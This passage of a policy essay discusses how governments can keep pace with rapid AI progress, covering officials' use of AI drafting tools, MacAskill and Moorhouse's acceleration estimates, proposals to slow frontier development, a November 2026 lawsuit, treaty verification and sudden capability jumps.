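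Flexible rules still need political will, because an official who doesn't want to act can leave a power unused or dispute a measurement. Legislators could let changes take effect unless somebody stops them, which would make inaction less harmful. But important rules could then change without anyone having to defend the change in a vote, so this approach suits technical details better than bans.

### Officials who use AI

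Government offices could shorten the delay by using AI themselves. The European Commission has started to do so, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Κομισιόν: Επιστρατεύει την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη για να γράφει καλύτερους νόμους* (2026). Commission staff use digital tools to find similar passages in different laws and flag overlaps, contradictions and chances to simplify. This is a sensible first use because EU law is enormous and a lawyer can check a flagged contradiction by reading two texts.

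Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also proposed that companies report data to the authorities only once, with AI helping officials use it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen wants AI to cut how often EU businesses…*). If the proposal works, regulators could notice changes sooner without asking companies for more paperwork.

There is little evidence that such tools speed up government. The Commission has published its aims for the drafting tools, but Oikonomikos Tachydromos gives no figures for time saved or errors caught. The Commission expects its 12 packages of simplified laws to save the economy €22.3 billion, but that estimate measures the effects of the new laws rather than how well the AI works.

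AI has already created extra work for legislators. *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026) reports that some AI-written amendments cited laws that do not exist, and that experts needed two days to refute one wrong legal answer. AI can produce a plausible legal argument in seconds, but checking it takes as long as before. If lobbyists sent a committee 50 wrong arguments, refuting them at two days each would take 100 days of expert work. Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, accepts that AI can help draft amendments but insists that members remain personally responsible for them.

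Tools given to the public can fail more visibly. New York City's official chatbot told businesses to break the law, which Narayanan and Kapoor blame on inadequate testing. They think governments can also be too cautious, because people who can't get clear answers about taxes or benefits from an agency will ask an unaccountable commercial chatbot instead.

AI probably helps most where officials can check its work easily. NIST could assess the lattice cryptography results in three days partly because they came with computer-checked proofs, but few policy questions come with proofs. A summary of 10,000 public comments saves little time if a civil servant has to read them all to trust it, though checking a random sample of 200 might show whether it was fair.

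Much of the delay also comes from disagreement. If AI halved the year of noticing and interpreting in the 42-month example and saved three months of drafting, the response would still take 33 months. National governments often ask for simpler laws and then weaken the Commission's proposals in negotiation because of disagreements, which drafting tools cannot resolve. They also don't always apply the laws they have passed. The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* reports that the Commission opened 874 cases against member states in the year to July 2026 and closed 499. Talks held before formal action had a better record, resolving 74 percent of the disputes they covered.

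### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even well-equipped governments could fall badly behind. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the amount needed for the same work falls by about 90 percent. This growth adds little while AI's research effort is small. But once it equals that of all human researchers, one more year at these rates would multiply the total about 13-fold. They conclude that AI would probably then produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

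Human decisions would not speed up along with AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real crisis, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision. At ten times the speed, 33 years' worth of change would happen in the 40 months the AI Act took.

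More research effort may bring much less progress than these figures suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect slower gains where experiments take time, as in drug development, and faster gains in mathematics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. METR's estimates imply that by October 2026 AI had raised the pace of progress at Anthropic to roughly 1.7 times its old rate, which is far from tenfold and applies only to AI research.

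Better AI advisers could help governments keep up, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons not to leave the hard problems until those advisers exist. Some dangers will arrive before the advisers do. Treaties take years to negotiate, and a president who takes office before the acceleration may still be in office when it ends. Some bargains are possible only while the outcome is unknown. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the future's wealth to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but once one country had won, it would have no reason to share.

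MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare now. In 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best public models, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend changing those rules and training staff before a crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a crisis unlikely, but they also want more technical expertise in government, along with early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Governments can fund these measures without first deciding how fast AI will advance.

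### Slowing AI down

The remaining option is to slow the technology. Growth during a governance lag depends only on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time. Making AI capability take twice as long to double therefore helps as much as halving the time a government takes to respond, which few reforms could achieve. With a 42-month lag, lengthening the doubling time from four months to eight cuts the growth in capability from about 1,400-fold to 38-fold.

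MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to make the fastest period of progress more manageable. A country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to proceed more cautiously. Governments could require safety tests before release, which would be reasonable even if nobody wanted a slowdown. More surprisingly, developers could speed up some research now, so that AI has fewer easy improvements to discover all at once later. The last idea is risky because it would bring powerful AI sooner and might not make the fastest period any slower.

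Kapoor and Narayanan object that strong restrictions have large downsides and are hard to sustain. They are most suspicious of measures that act on predicted harm, burden companies that make a tool instead of the people who misuse it, and bypass the ordinary lawmaking process. They cite encryption as a warning. The American government limited exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, so strict controls in the 1990s would have prevented a lot of good.

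The objection applies more to limits on who may have AI than to limits on how fast the frontier advances. Techniques for building models are widely known, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best, so restricting access to an existing ability would require increasingly intrusive controls. Slowing the frontier would at least delay the next ability for everyone. Even Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they oppose preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

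A lawsuit in San Francisco tests whether existing law can force a slowdown. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

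The suit needs no new legislation, so it skips the stage where governments often lose the most time. But a judge would have to settle a question of national policy, and any order to stop would probably lead to years of appeals. Even a complete victory would bind only five American companies, leaving Chinese developers free to continue. If the case survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, they may at least obtain some of the evidence that regulators lack, much of which the companies hold.

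### Checking that a rival has slowed down

A lasting slowdown would need both the United States and China to take part, and each would want proof that the other was complying. Compliance is easier to verify for nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is difficult to make and to hide. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent material for AI, and they note that even limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, a permanent inspection agency and sometimes military force.

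Advanced chips come closest, since the largest training runs fill data centers that inspectors could visit. But better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. A training run that fills a data center today would need a ninth of the space in two years and a twenty-seventh in three. To keep the same abilities out of reach, a treaty would have to lower its limit on training runs at the same rate, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

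Inspectors would have an easier job if the treaty aimed only to slow the most advanced systems. These will probably continue to need far more computing power than older ones, so a country that wanted to race ahead in secret would have to hide a large number of computers. It could still improve its algorithms in an ordinary office, or use its permitted computers to run more AI systems that do research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's researchers similarly responded to limits on the company's newest models by switching to other models.

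Verification would not have to be perfect. If cheating gained a country two months and inspectors would probably discover it within six, the country might not be very tempted to cheat. But if AI could improve itself so quickly that a two-month lead was decisive, even good inspections would be too slow. Countries would therefore find an agreement easier to keep if they made it before progress reached that speed.

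### If progress comes in jumps

Genewein and colleagues think AI may bring a series of transformative changes rather than a single one when it reaches human level. If these changes come suddenly, some ways for institutions to catch up will work better than others.

Slow adoption would still protect most workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but a company won't reorganize around a much better model within days. A labor ministry would therefore keep most of its time to respond, while a cybersecurity agency would lose nearly all of it because attackers could use the new ability at once.

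Broad duties also remain effective after a sudden jump in AI capabilities, since they apply to a new model on the day it comes out. A review scheduled for 2029 would come too late for a jump in 2027. Delegated powers help if the agency can act within weeks. A trigger works if the rule behind it is ready, but a model that improves suddenly may pass several thresholds before anyone has measured the first. An unreleased model may not set off a trigger at all unless developers have to report their internal tests.

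AI tools would help only officials who already had permission to use them and knew their weaknesses. Buying software and training staff take months, so a department that starts after the jump in AI capabilities will miss the period when it most needs help.

Slowing the average pace of AI progress would do little to protect against a sudden jump, because capability could stay flat for a year and then quadruple in a day. Testing before release would help much more. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave selected organizations about two months to fix their software before a similar model went on general sale. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions delay access by only months, but if a hospital is told what to fix, two months can be very useful even if it takes 30 days to install a fix.

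Backups, spare suppliers and practiced emergency plans are the most dependable protection against a surprise because they don't require knowing which AI ability will arrive next. They become less effective if surprises come too close together. If shocks come every year, a health service that needs two years to recover from each one will still be recovering from the first when the next arrives.
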